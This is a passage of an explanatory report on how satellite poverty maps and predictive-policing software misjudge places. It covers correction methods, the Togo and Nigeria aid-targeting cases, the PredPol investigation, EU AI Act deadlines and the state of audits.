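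The cuts extend beyond this programme and fall hardest on poor countries. For *A Rapid Assessment of Impact and Resilience on National Statistical Systems* (2025), the same task force questioned statistical offices in 130 low- and middle-income countries. Of the 68 that replied, 45 had lost funding since January 2025, including all 11 from low-income countries. The losses affected 181 surveys, of which offices cancelled about one in six and delayed about three in ten. More than three-quarters of the affected surveys in upper-middle-income countries were still going ahead, compared with about a third in poorer countries. Nearly half of the offices didn't reply, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the pattern suggests the label gap between richer and poorer countries will widen.

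Old surveys are a poor substitute for new ones. Zheng and colleagues compared an earlier census with the wealth of the same places about ten years later and found an R² of only 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. New satellite images can partly make up for outdated surveys. Tempov, a model the team trained on old labels, stayed fairly accurate when applied to recent images, but confirming this in any given country still takes some recent survey data.

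## Can a biased map be corrected after it is made?

People who use a map often can't retrain the model behind it, but they can adjust its predictions. This can make the averages for regions or groups of places much more accurate, but it does much less to identify the poorest places, because it adds no new information about any single place. If a poor district and a slightly richer one have the same predicted score, most corrections give both the same new score.

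### Separate corrections for cities and villages

Aiken and colleagues' wealth maps of ten countries on average made villages look richer than they were and cities poorer. The researchers tried two kinds of recalibration to correct this.

Mean recalibration shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount, so that the group's average prediction matches its average wealth in the training data. Suppose villages average 25 in the training survey and 31 on the map, while city districts average 60 in the survey and 52 on the map. The method subtracts 6 from every village's score and adds 8 to every city district's.

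When the team knew which places were urban, the adjustment often brought the rural share of their simulated aid closer to the correct share. It raised R² and the rank correlation by at most 0.02, so it hardly improved the ranking of places across a country.

The shift suits a map whose only error is shrinkage. If built-up land also raises the map's wealth scores, poor city districts are already overrated, and the shift raises their scores further. In the example, a city district with a true score of 15 moves from a mapped score of 45 to 53. Mean recalibration increased the rural share of aid across the ten countries, which was the wrong direction for the Philippines and the United States, where that share was already too high under the original map. In Mexico, the rural share was slightly too low under the original map and too high after recalibration.

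Threshold recalibration does not change the predictions but sets a separate cut-off for each group. If 90% of the poorest fifth of surveyed places are rural, the programme fills 90% of its slots with the lowest-scoring villages and the rest with the lowest-scoring city districts. When urban status was known, the resulting rural share was statistically indistinguishable from the correct one in all ten countries.

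As Aiken and colleagues point out, the design of the test made this result likely. They split the places at random, so the training places had nearly the same mix of urban and rural poverty as the test places, and the method copied the right shares from the first group to the second. A real programme would copy them from a survey that might be ten years old or cover only some provinces. Threshold recalibration also leaves the order of the villages unchanged, so it can't improve the choice between them.

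Both methods require data on which places are urban. When the team predicted urban status from the satellite images instead, mean recalibration brought no significant improvement in most countries, and threshold recalibration did not help either. The team suggests that the predictions of wealth and urban status are so closely related that predicted urban status adds little information. An official list of urban places avoids this problem if it covers the whole map and defines "urban" as the survey does.

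### Undoing shrinkage in an average

Researchers also use poverty maps to calculate statistics, such as how much an aid project raised wealth. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud worked out how shrinkage affects such a figure. If each prediction equals k × truth + m, then the difference between the average predictions for places with and without the project is

(k × true average with project + m) − (k × true average without + m) = k × true effect.

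The constant m cancels out but k does not. If the project raised wealth by 5 points and k is 0.6, the map shows an effect of 3 points. Adding more places makes this estimate more precise but does not correct the error.

The linear correction reverses the equation:

corrected score = (prediction − m) ÷ k

Developers can estimate a map's bias from surveyed places that they held out of training. They fit a straight line to those places, prediction = k × true score + m, then correct each mapped score by subtracting m and dividing by k. With k at 0.6 and m at 16, a mapped score of 22 becomes 10. A 3-point effect measured from the map becomes 5 points, because m cancels out when one score is subtracted from another.

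Real predictions also scatter around the line, and dividing by 0.6 makes this scatter two-thirds larger. The scatter mostly cancels in an average over many places, but for a single village the corrected score is usually further from the truth than the original.

The correction also assumes that, among places with the same true wealth, the model's errors are unrelated to the project. A project that installs street lights would probably break this assumption if the model uses night lights, because the new lamps would raise its wealth estimates even if wealth stayed the same. Comparisons between cities and villages can break it too. Suppose a model uses urban features as a proxy for wealth and rates city districts six points higher than equally wealthy villages. Dividing by 0.6 removes the shrinkage but widens this error to ten points.

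### Corrections for maps with several peaks

The linear correction stretches the whole map around a single point. In many countries, though, predicted wealth has two peaks, one for villages and one for towns, and the model may pull each place towards the nearer one. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud propose a correction for this based on a formula named after the statistician Maurice Tweedie:

corrected score = prediction − σ² × slope of the log density at that prediction

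The density measures how common each predicted score is, and σ² is the variance of the model's errors. Below a peak in the density, the slope is positive and the correction lowers the score, while above a peak it raises the score. This counteracts the model's tendency to pull unusual places towards common scores.

Suppose the predictions form a single bell curve with an average of 40 and a variance of 150, and σ² is 100. At a prediction of 22, the slope of the log density is (40 − 22) ÷ 150 = 0.12, so Tweedie's correction gives 22 − 100 × 0.12 = 10. The linear correction gives the same score, as it always does for a bell curve. The two differ when the predictions have two peaks, for instance at 25 and 60. A town district with a prediction of 50 lies below the town peak at 60, so Tweedie's correction lowers its score, whereas a linear stretch around an average of 40 would raise it.

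Ratledge and colleagues (2022) instead reduced shrinkage during training. They sort the training places into five equal groups by true wealth, work out the average error in each, and add a penalty for the worst one:

loss = average squared error + λ × largest squared average error among the five groups

If the poorest fifth of places are overestimated by 8 points on average and no other group is further off, the penalty is λ × 64. Training can then reduce the loss by lowering predictions for the poorest places, even if this makes predictions less accurate overall. Only people who can retrain the model can use this method.

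### Correcting an average with new surveys

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of new labels to measure the map's average error and subtract it:

corrected average = average prediction − average of (prediction − truth) at the labelled places

If the map gives a district an average wealth of 45, and its predictions are 4 points too high on average at the surveyed places, the corrected average is 41. The method requires that the surveyed places represent the district and that the model did not train on them, since a model's errors on its training data are usually smaller than its errors elsewhere. It doesn't assume that the errors follow a straight line or a bell curve.

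This can save a lot of fieldwork, because the uncertainty of the average then depends mainly on how much the map's errors vary, rather than on how much wealth varies between places, as in a plain survey. If the map's R² is 0.75, the errors have a quarter of the variance of wealth, so 100 surveyed places give about as precise an average as 400 would without the map. Less accurate maps save less fieldwork. If the R² within cities is only 0.3, 100 surveyed places there give about the same precision as 143 would without the map.

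Correcting a map's national average doesn't correct the averages for different parts of the country. Suppose half the places are urban and the map overestimates them by 10 points, while it underestimates the rural half by 2. The average error is +4 points. Subtracting 4 from every place makes the national average correct but leaves urban places 6 points too high and rural places 6 points too low.

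Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi (2023) proved in *Fair Spatial Indexing* that, for models that predict probabilities, the average gap between predicted and actual rates across neighbourhoods is at least as large as the gap for the whole area, however the area is divided. The wealth example fits this rule: before the correction, the average gap across the two halves was 6 points and the national gap was 4. A small national error is therefore no evidence that the regional errors are small. To get correct urban and rural averages, a researcher has to apply prediction-powered inference to each group separately, with labels from both.

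### How the corrections performed

Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud compared the methods on simulated data, where they knew the true effects. A slope of 1 means that estimated effects are the right size on average, and a slope below 1 means that they are too small:

| | Average error | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Quintile penalty | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% of places labelled | 0.19 | 0.99 |
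| Linear correction | 0.05 | 1.01 |
| Tweedie's correction | 0.04 | 1.00 |

Simulations tend to favour methods that make the same assumptions, so the tests on real data matter more. These used about 69,000 survey clusters in 30 African countries, with three-fifths for training, a fifth for calibrating the corrections and a fifth for testing. The ordinary models had an R² of 0.74 to 0.76 and a k of 0.79. Training with the quintile penalty raised k to 0.99 but lowered R² to between 0.67 and 0.70.

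Tweedie's correction made estimates of average wealth in districts and municipalities somewhat more accurate. The slope rose from 0.83 to 0.90, and the average error fell from 2.67 to 2.39 points. In regions with at least 100 survey clusters, the corrected slope was 0.99.

The team then studied aid projects funded by the World Bank and the Chinese government. For each type of project, they compared surveyed villages in districts that had received that type three to eight years earlier with villages elsewhere. They calculated the difference in wealth once from the survey's wealth scores and once from the map, and checked how well the two agreed. This tests whether a map can replace a survey, but the differences are not careful estimates of what the aid achieved.

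| | Slope | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Linear correction | 1.22 | 2.99 |
| Tweedie's correction | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Prediction-powered inference, 10% of places labelled | 0.98 | 0.73 |

In the appendix to Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud's paper, the linear correction more than quadrupled the error, and more calibration data did not help. This contradicts their conclusion that the linear correction, like their other one, brings the estimates into line with the surveys.

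The correction overshot because the map shrank differences between single survey clusters to 79% of their true size, but shrank differences between places with and without projects only to 96%. The shrinkage may have been smaller in the second case because the two groups of places differed in ways that images show well, such as how built-up they were. Dividing 0.96 by 0.79 gives 1.22, the slope in the table. A correction calibrated on single clusters can therefore be far too strong for a comparison between larger areas. It would be safer to estimate k from the same kind of average that the map will be used for.

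Tweedie's correction avoided the overshoot partly because the team weakened it. The formula requires the variance of the model's errors on new places, but they estimated σ from the training places, where errors are smaller. They recommend this because estimating it from held-out places led to overcorrection when a model had trained for longer. The precaution is sensible, but the good result depends on it and the theory doesn't justify it. A team with a different model would need to check whether the same choice works for that model.

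Label errors increase shrinkage, and Tweedie's correction reduced their effect. When the team randomly shuffled 30% of the labels used for training and calibration, the uncorrected slope in the aid comparison fell to 0.64 and the average error rose to 3.91 points. With the correction, the slope was 1.05 and the error was 1.32 points. The test matters because survey labels already contain errors, including deliberate location shifts that protect respondents.

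With enough new labels, prediction-powered inference outperformed Tweedie's correction in the aid comparison. It also has the weakest assumptions, so it's the better choice for anyone who can afford a new survey, though many can't now that the main survey programme has lost most of its funding. The other corrections rely on old labels and can fail when the new places differ from the old ones. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud also warn that if the size of the errors varies, a single value of σ will correct too much in some places and too little in others. They advise developers to correct a map only if a test on held-out places shows clear shrinkage, and to repeat the test afterwards.

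### Why better averages don't change who is selected

Applying the same linear correction to every score on a map does not change the order of the places. Subtracting 16 from every score and dividing by 0.6 lowers the poorest-looking village's score, but the village still ranks last. A programme that aids the poorest fifth of places will therefore choose the same places and miss the same share of poor villages, and the map's rank correlation with true wealth will not change.

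Recalibrating the mean separately for urban and rural places can change who is selected, because it shifts one group relative to the other, but it keeps the order within each group. Tweedie's correction can swap places whose scores lie in the dip between two peaks of the score distribution, but it uses only the predicted scores, so the swaps add no evidence about which place is poorer.

A programme with a fixed poverty line does select different places after a linear correction, though the selection is not always better. In the earlier bell curve, k is 0.6 and the average is 40. If the programme aids every place with a score below 20, about 10% of places truly qualify.

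| | Places below the line on the map | Share of truly poor places found | Share of selected places that are truly poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 5% | 33% | 67% |
| After linear correction | 16% | 69% | 44% |

The corrected map finds twice as many poor places but selects three times as many places in total, and most of the additional ones are above the line. The programme could have got the same list by using the original map and raising the cut-off from 20 to 28. Selecting more places may well be worthwhile if missing a poor village is worse than aiding a less poor one, but that is a policy choice, not a matter of accuracy.

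The corrected map also overstates the share of places that are poor, at 16% instead of 10%. Stretching the map's values by a factor of about 1.29 instead of 1.67 would put the right share below the line, but it would underestimate the effect of the aid project, turning the 3 points on the map into 3.9 instead of 5. A map corrected for averages is therefore wrong for counting the poor, and anyone who publishes a single corrected version should state which use it is for.

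### Evening out errors between regions

Other methods adjust finished predictions to make a model fairer between regions, but the result depends on where the region boundaries are drawn. Equalizing errors between two halves of a city can still leave large differences between smaller districts.

Kyriakopoulos, Sacharidis and colleagues designed *PROMIS* (2025) to resist this kind of gerrymandering. It adjusts a model's outputs to minimise an unfairness score that is meant to remain valid when someone redraws the boundaries. The user limits how far performance may move from the original model's. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals or training data, so an agency could apply it to a product it had bought. The researchers report that, on real datasets, it left less spatial bias than other post-processing methods, with little loss of performance.

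Shaham, Ghinita and Shahabi change the boundaries. Their main algorithm trains a model on a fine grid, uses the results to draw new neighbourhoods so that groups are treated more evenly, then retrains the model using the new neighbourhood as each person's location. Because this requires retraining, it can't correct a finished map. The improvement also applies to the neighbourhoods the algorithm drew, and may not hold for the wards or districts that a council uses.

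Adjusting a model's outputs can't make it better at telling two kinds of place apart. If it gives similar scores to slums and to ordinary dense blocks in one city, lowering the cut-off there will find more slums but also mislabel more ordinary blocks as slums.

### Leaving some places blank

Developers can withhold a model's predictions where it has no relevant training data. To decide where to do this, Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose finding a map's area of applicability, which they define as the area where the error measured in cross-validation holds on average.

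For every place on the map, the method calculates the distance between the model's inputs there, such as rainfall or the brightness of each colour band, and those of the most similar training point. This distance is called the dissimilarity index. The method also calculates the index for the training points during cross-validation, to show how unfamiliar the test points were when the developers measured the error. Any place with a higher index than those test points is outside the area of applicability.

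Suppose the test points in cross-validation had a dissimilarity to the training data of up to 0.5. With that limit, the method keeps the prediction for a valley at 0.3 and removes the one for a desert at 0.9, even if the desert is closer to the training points in kilometres. The limit depends on how the developers split the data. Holding out whole blocks of territory makes the test points less similar to the training data, which raises the limit and the measured error, so the map covers a larger area but has a larger stated error.

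A place inside the area may still be poorly covered, because one similar training point can be enough to include it. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024), which describes software for the method, therefore adds a count of the training points within the limit. A user can then distinguish a district that resembles fifty labelled places from one that resembles a single place.

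The area of applicability can detect inputs unlike the training data, but it misses cases where the model is wrong about inputs that look familiar. For example, a poor, crowded city district may look just like richer districts in the training data, so it would fall inside the area even though the model would overestimate its wealth. The method is therefore useful against gaps caused by missing labels, but much less useful against the urban-rural proxy.

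Developers can also withhold predictions when the model is too uncertain. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues give each neighbourhood a range of plausible wealth scores. They classify a neighbourhood as above or below the poverty line only if the whole range falls on one side, and otherwise call it indeterminate.

They set the width of the ranges using surveyed neighbourhoods that were not used to train the model. They adjust the ranges until no more than a chosen share, such as 5%, of the neighbourhoods truly below the line are wrongly classified as above it, and do the same separately for neighbourhoods above the line. This limits both kinds of mistake but leaves many places undecided. The model's ranges before adjustment happened to meet both 5% limits, but they left more than half of the neighbourhoods undecided.

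Their simulated aid programme sends survey teams to the undecided places. It tries different levels of caution about paying without a visit and picks the one that leaves the most aid for each eligible recipient. This approach delivered substantially more aid than the other strategies they tried. It also changes who gets aid, because the visits supply information that the map lacks. A linear correction can't do this for a programme that selects by rank.

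The 5% limit is an average, so error rates could still differ widely between urban and rural places. If a tenth of the poor neighbourhoods are urban, the programme could wrongly exclude 32% of them and 2% of the rural ones and still meet the limit. Adjusting the ranges separately for urban and rural places would prevent this, if the surveys cover enough poor urban neighbourhoods. The guarantee also holds only if the new places resemble the surveyed ones, so a programme that moves into a new country needs some surveys there before it can rely on the limit.

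## What happens when such models guide real decisions, and who checks them?

Governments have used satellite maps and phone records to decide who receives emergency aid. In Togo and Nigeria, these methods found more of the poor than most of the alternatives available at the time, but they still missed many. Harm to particular people is much harder to document, even in policing, where critics worry most. Independent audits are rare, and the EU's main requirements for high-risk AI systems don't apply until December 2027.

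### Who missed out in Togo

In April 2020 the government of Togo launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme for people who had lost work in the pandemic. The government had no register of poor households, and the last census, from 2011, had no data on wealth. The first phase paid people in and around the capital whose voter registration listed an informal occupation.

For a second phase in the countryside, the government worked with the charity GiveDirectly and a team of researchers. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. A satellite-based wealth map ranked Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, and the programme covered the 100 poorest. A second model then estimated the poverty of each phone subscriber in those cantons from records of calls, texts and other phone use. It had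 learned the link between phone use and poverty from a survey of 8,915 people in September 2020.

The budget covered 29% of people in the chosen cantons. The phone model missed 53% of those who were in the poorest 29% by the survey's measure. That measure was a score based on a few easily observed traits, and it explained about 48% of the variation in consumption. The survey covered only people whose phone records placed them in the chosen cantons, so the 53% excludes anyone the satellite map missed in the other 297 cantons.

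Many people dropped out before the model scored them. About 40% of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to sign up, and 72% of them succeeded, after four attempts on average. Multiplying these figures by the 47% that the model found suggests that about one in seven poor voters in the chosen cantons received money. This estimate is rough because the three steps aren't independent.

The phone requirement was more likely to exclude women. In rural areas, 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did, although people in Togo often share phones. The researchers found that the model was no more likely to miss poor women than poor men, but they tested only households with phone records, so the test couldn't detect the exclusion of women with no phone at all.

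### Compared with what?

An error rate of 53% sounds damning, but the government had to choose some method. Aiken and colleagues ran several others on the same data with the same budget. The table gives the share of the poorest 29% that each would have missed, in the real rural programme and in a simulated national one:

| | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53% | 50% |
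| Everyone in the poorest prefectures | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| People in informal occupations (the first phase's rule) | 78% | 76% |
| People in the poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Score from a full household register | – | 37% |

The officials' original rule would have found fewer poor people than a lottery. That isn't quite a fair test, because they had designed the rule to reach people who lost work in the lockdown, not the poorest. In the national simulation, paying farm workers did slightly better than the phone model. A household register would have done much better, but Togo didn't have one.

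A uniform payment would have excluded nobody who managed to register, but dividing the rural budget of $4 million among all 154,238 registrants would have given each about $26. The researchers compared the options with a formula that values an extra dollar more highly when it goes to a poorer person. By this measure, every targeting method beat the uniform payment, provided the programme chose the number of recipients well. The formula counts only what people can consume, so it leaves out the distress of poor families the programme turns away.

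The model's advantage also fades quickly. When the model or phone data was about 18 months old, the share of payments that reached the poor fell by 10% to 14%, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing recipients by area.

Nigeria's government faced a similar choice when it had to pick places for a pandemic cash programme that would eventually reach about a million people. Without a poverty map, it had only the latest Demographic and Health Survey, which had visited just 13.8% of the country's 8,808 wards. In *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, Smythe and Blumenstock (2022) compared a satellite-based map with this survey, checking both against a separate survey of 22,110 households. They simulated paying everyone in the poorest wards until the money had reached about 7.3 million people. When they used the map to choose wards, 92%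 of recipients were poor, compared with 79% when they used the Demographic and Health Survey.

The map did better than the survey because it covered more wards. In the wards the survey covered, the two were equally accurate, and the map was trained on that survey's data. To choose among the other wards, the researchers had to fill in missing wealth figures, and a method less harsh on the survey raised its result from 79% to 87%. The main figures also cover the whole country, while the programme served the urban poor, and satellite models rank Nigeria's city districts less accurately than its villages.

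Some unfairness in Nigeria came from the rule of paying whole wards. Even with perfect knowledge of which wards were poorest, this rule would have given Hausa speakers more than their share and Igbo speakers less. Households headed by women received too little under every method. A better map wouldn't correct this, because poor people in these underserved groups often live in wards that aren't poor on average.

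Zheng and colleagues found in Mozambique that an old census can be a worse guide than a biased map. A biased map can therefore be the fairest method available, but a government can know this only by testing it against the method it would otherwise use.

### Flood maps and missing roofs

There is less evidence from disaster work. Matuszczyk and colleagues give more detail on the audit of the flood-vulnerability system in Karonga, Malawi. The system's training data contained few thatched roofs, so it detected them less often than metal ones. It also sorted walls into brick or concrete, and because many houses had walls of other materials, it misclassified 26% of them. The auditors advised against using the system.

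That verdict came before the system went into use, so the audit documents errors that could have deprived people of aid, not aid that anyone lost. The audit of building datasets in Tanzania and the Philippines likewise counted missed buildings, not households that a relief team failed to reach.

### How a crime forecast can confirm itself

Place-based predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur, usually from police records of past incidents. It can go wrong in a way that a poverty map usually doesn't, because its output affects the data it later learns from:

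1. The software ranks districts by their recorded crime.
2. The police send patrols to the districts at the top.
3. Officers there record offences that nobody would have recorded without them.
4. The new records enter the data, and the same districts rank higher the next day.

Suppose two districts have equal crime, but the records list 11 incidents for one and 10 for the other. The police have one patrol and always send it to the district with the higher count. The patrol can find crime only in the first district, so that count rises while the other stays at 10, and the patrol never moves.

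Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied a milder rule, in which the chance of a patrol visiting a district is proportional to that district's share of the records. They assumed that officers find crime at its true rate. If two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols is random and depends on the initial records, so it does not reflect the equal rates. If the rates are 10% and 11%, all patrols eventually go to the district with the higher rate.

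The second district can take a very long time to dominate the records. If the two districts begin with equal records, the second one's would have to grow roughly 30 billion-fold before they made up nine-tenths of the total. With rates of 10% and 20%, they would need to grow only 81-fold. Under this rule, the loop is a practical danger when districts differ substantially or start with unequal records, and much less of one when the difference is slight.

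Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If two districts have crime rates of 10% and 20%, the first has a third of the crime. Under a formula derived by Ensign and colleagues, it gets 27% of the patrols if residents' reports and officers' own discoveries carry equal weight, and 9% if reports carry a tenth of the total weight. Ensign and colleagues also show that adjusting the records before the software uses them can remove the loop.

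### What investigators found in American cities

*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021), an investigation by the American news outlet The Markup with Gizmodo, is the largest published analysis of real crime forecasts. Reporters found predictions from PredPol, then a leading product, on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, sent to 38 law enforcement agencies between 2018 and 2021. Each prediction marked a box 500 feet (about 150 metres) on a side where a crime was likely during a given shift.

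The software was more likely to predict crime in areas with fewer White residents, and it made more predictions for poorer areas. In Elgin, Illinois, it made 2,900 predictions over 29 months for one low-income housing complex and 154 for a mostly White area four miles away. Arrest records from 11 cities showed that places with many predictions already had high arrest rates, so the software was largely recommending places that officers already visited often.

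PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, criticised the analysis for relying on reports "found on the internet" and called the data incomplete and erroneous, but he didn't dispute that the reports were genuine. He said the software mirrored reported crime, used no data on race and relied on what victims told the police. The company's founders had calculated in 2018 that their algorithm would have targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods in Indianapolis up to 400% more than White ones. They also devised a version that targeted neighbourhoods more evenly but matched later crime reports less well. The company didn't adopt it because, MacDonald said, it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates".

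Higher crime forecasts for some places aren't biased if crime really is higher there. But victims don't report crime evenly. The American Bureau of Justice Statistics found that only 40% of violent crimes in 2020 were reported to the police, and that White and better-off victims were less likely to report them. Forecasts built on such reports will therefore understate crime in rich White areas, even if the police never act on the forecasts.

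Evidence of harm to individuals is weaker than evidence of the disparity. The Markup couldn't establish whether officers went to the places the software flagged, or whether the predictions led to any arrests. In Elgin, a tenant received an eviction notice after police arrested her children's father at the housing complex during a period when the software had predicted crime there. She blamed the arrest for the notice, but the police said the prediction hadn't led to the arrest.

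Only one department, in Plainfield, New Jersey, supplied more than a few days of patrol records, and it seems hardly to have used the product. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that officers visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations in 2018, and officials called even those visits coincidental. Of the 23,631 predictions that officers didn't visit, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type. That hit rate made the forecasts nearly useless for planning patrols, but it doesn't show that they were worse than chance, since any one block rarely has a crime in a given shift. The feedback loop can't have run through the software in Plainfield, because officers weren't following its predictions. The company, by then called Geolitica, was due to close at the end of 2023.

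Police who drop the software usually return to hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6* calls the evidence for hot-spot policing some of the strongest in criminology, but this method also depends on police records. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, 2026) simulated 300 days of predictive and hot-spot policing in Baltimore under eight settings, which varied the number of officers, the types of crime and whether residents' reports counted.

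PredPol's published method caught the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings. It also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in share of police in five settings, and in police relative to crime in six. Both this method and hot-spot mapping became more uneven over time. The researchers conclude that the predictive method's bias grew faster and might exceed that of hot-spot mapping in a longer run. Their results are mixed, however, because hot-spot mapping based on the latest month had the fastest-growing gap in share of police in five settings. In some settings the extra officers went to White neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city's records.

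### What European law requires, and when

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is the most detailed law that could force developers to check for such errors. Matuszczyk and colleagues match its Articles 9 to 15, which cover high-risk systems, to the kinds of bias that affect maps. Article 10 matters most because it requires training and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative. Under a recital, the data should also reflect the geographical setting where people will use the system. Other articles require developers to analyse risks, document the system, tell users its limits, allow human oversight and guard against feedback loops.

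They argue that many geospatial systems already in use count as high-risk, including predictive policing, flood-vulnerability maps and tools that allocate public resources. That reading may be too broad, because the Act lists particular high-risk tasks within each area, and several involve judgements about individual people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit. A model that ranks villages by wealth or city blocks by expected crime could fall outside that list. The Act also generally doesn't apply to a government that uses a map outside the EU, as Togo did.

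Their date for the high-risk duties, August 2027, is out of date. The EU published an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on 24 July 2026, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new timetable:

| | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Already in force |
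| Enforcement powers for national authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for stand-alone systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, no developer of a poverty or flood map has to meet Articles 9 to 15. Auditors may get some help sooner, because the new law widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Checking whether a map fails a particular ethnic group often requires such data.

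### Few audits, and fewer of maps

Matuszczyk and colleagues found only a few published audits of European spatial data, such as tests of map layers showing vegetation or paved ground, and almost none that examined AI models. Their search was exploratory, so they may have missed some.

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, and ten to fifteen by its strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector alone. The published audits it describes concern hospitals, teenage pregnancy, face recognition and speech, and none concerns a satellite map.

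They found no full published audit in Sub-Saharan Africa, though this depends on how an audit is defined. The Tanzanian part of the building audit examined datasets, and the Malawian flood system wasn't yet in use. Both are also auditors with an interest in more auditing, but a few missed cases wouldn't close a gap this large.

Their own organisation, Eticas, carried out 13 lighter assessments in Africa and Asia with the German development agency GIZ. These included building detection for rural electricity planning in Uganda, landslide warnings in Rwanda and crop maps in the Indian state of Telangana. For the Telangana maps, Eticas recommended that the developers disclose how they define crop areas and choose samples before anyone uses the maps to plan farming. The developers had willingly shared code and data, but there was no reward for acting on the advice.

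### What a useful audit of a map would contain

An audit should begin with the decision that the map will guide and report errors at the cut-off the programme will use, because a general accuracy score can be badly misleading. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe a Latin American system that scores children's risk of harm. Its developers reported a score of 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect, yet at the threshold for raising an alert, the system missed about one in four of the children whom the authorities later separated from their families. An audit of a poverty map should likewise report the share of poor households that the programme would leave out, separately for towns, villages and historically excluded groups.

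Auditors should also check whether the model predicts the right thing. The developers of the child-risk system chose to predict entry into a protection programme because they could predict it best, although many abused children never enter one. A map trained on household assets needs the same scrutiny when it is used to find people who can't afford enough food.

Auditors should test the map on a large enough new sample of points from the area where officials will use it, and list the places that supplied no training labels. The child-risk system scored 16- and 17-year-olds every month although its developers had left that age group out of training, and a map can similarly include predictions for a whole province that supplied no training labels.

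Officials also need to know how the alternative they would otherwise use performs on the same sample with the same budget, as in Togo. The Togo study also counted people who were excluded because they lacked a phone or voter card or because their registration failed, whom an audit of the model alone would not count. For police software, it is essential to record which forecasts officers followed, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a feedback loop is running.

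Finally, someone other than the developers should evaluate these models and publish the results. The researchers who evaluated the Togolese and Nigerian methods had helped to build them. Eticas delivered its audit of the child-risk system, which covered 3.9 million children, in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned the audit have never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding. Such a condition could take effect well before any regulator's rules and could apply in countries that the European law doesn't cover.
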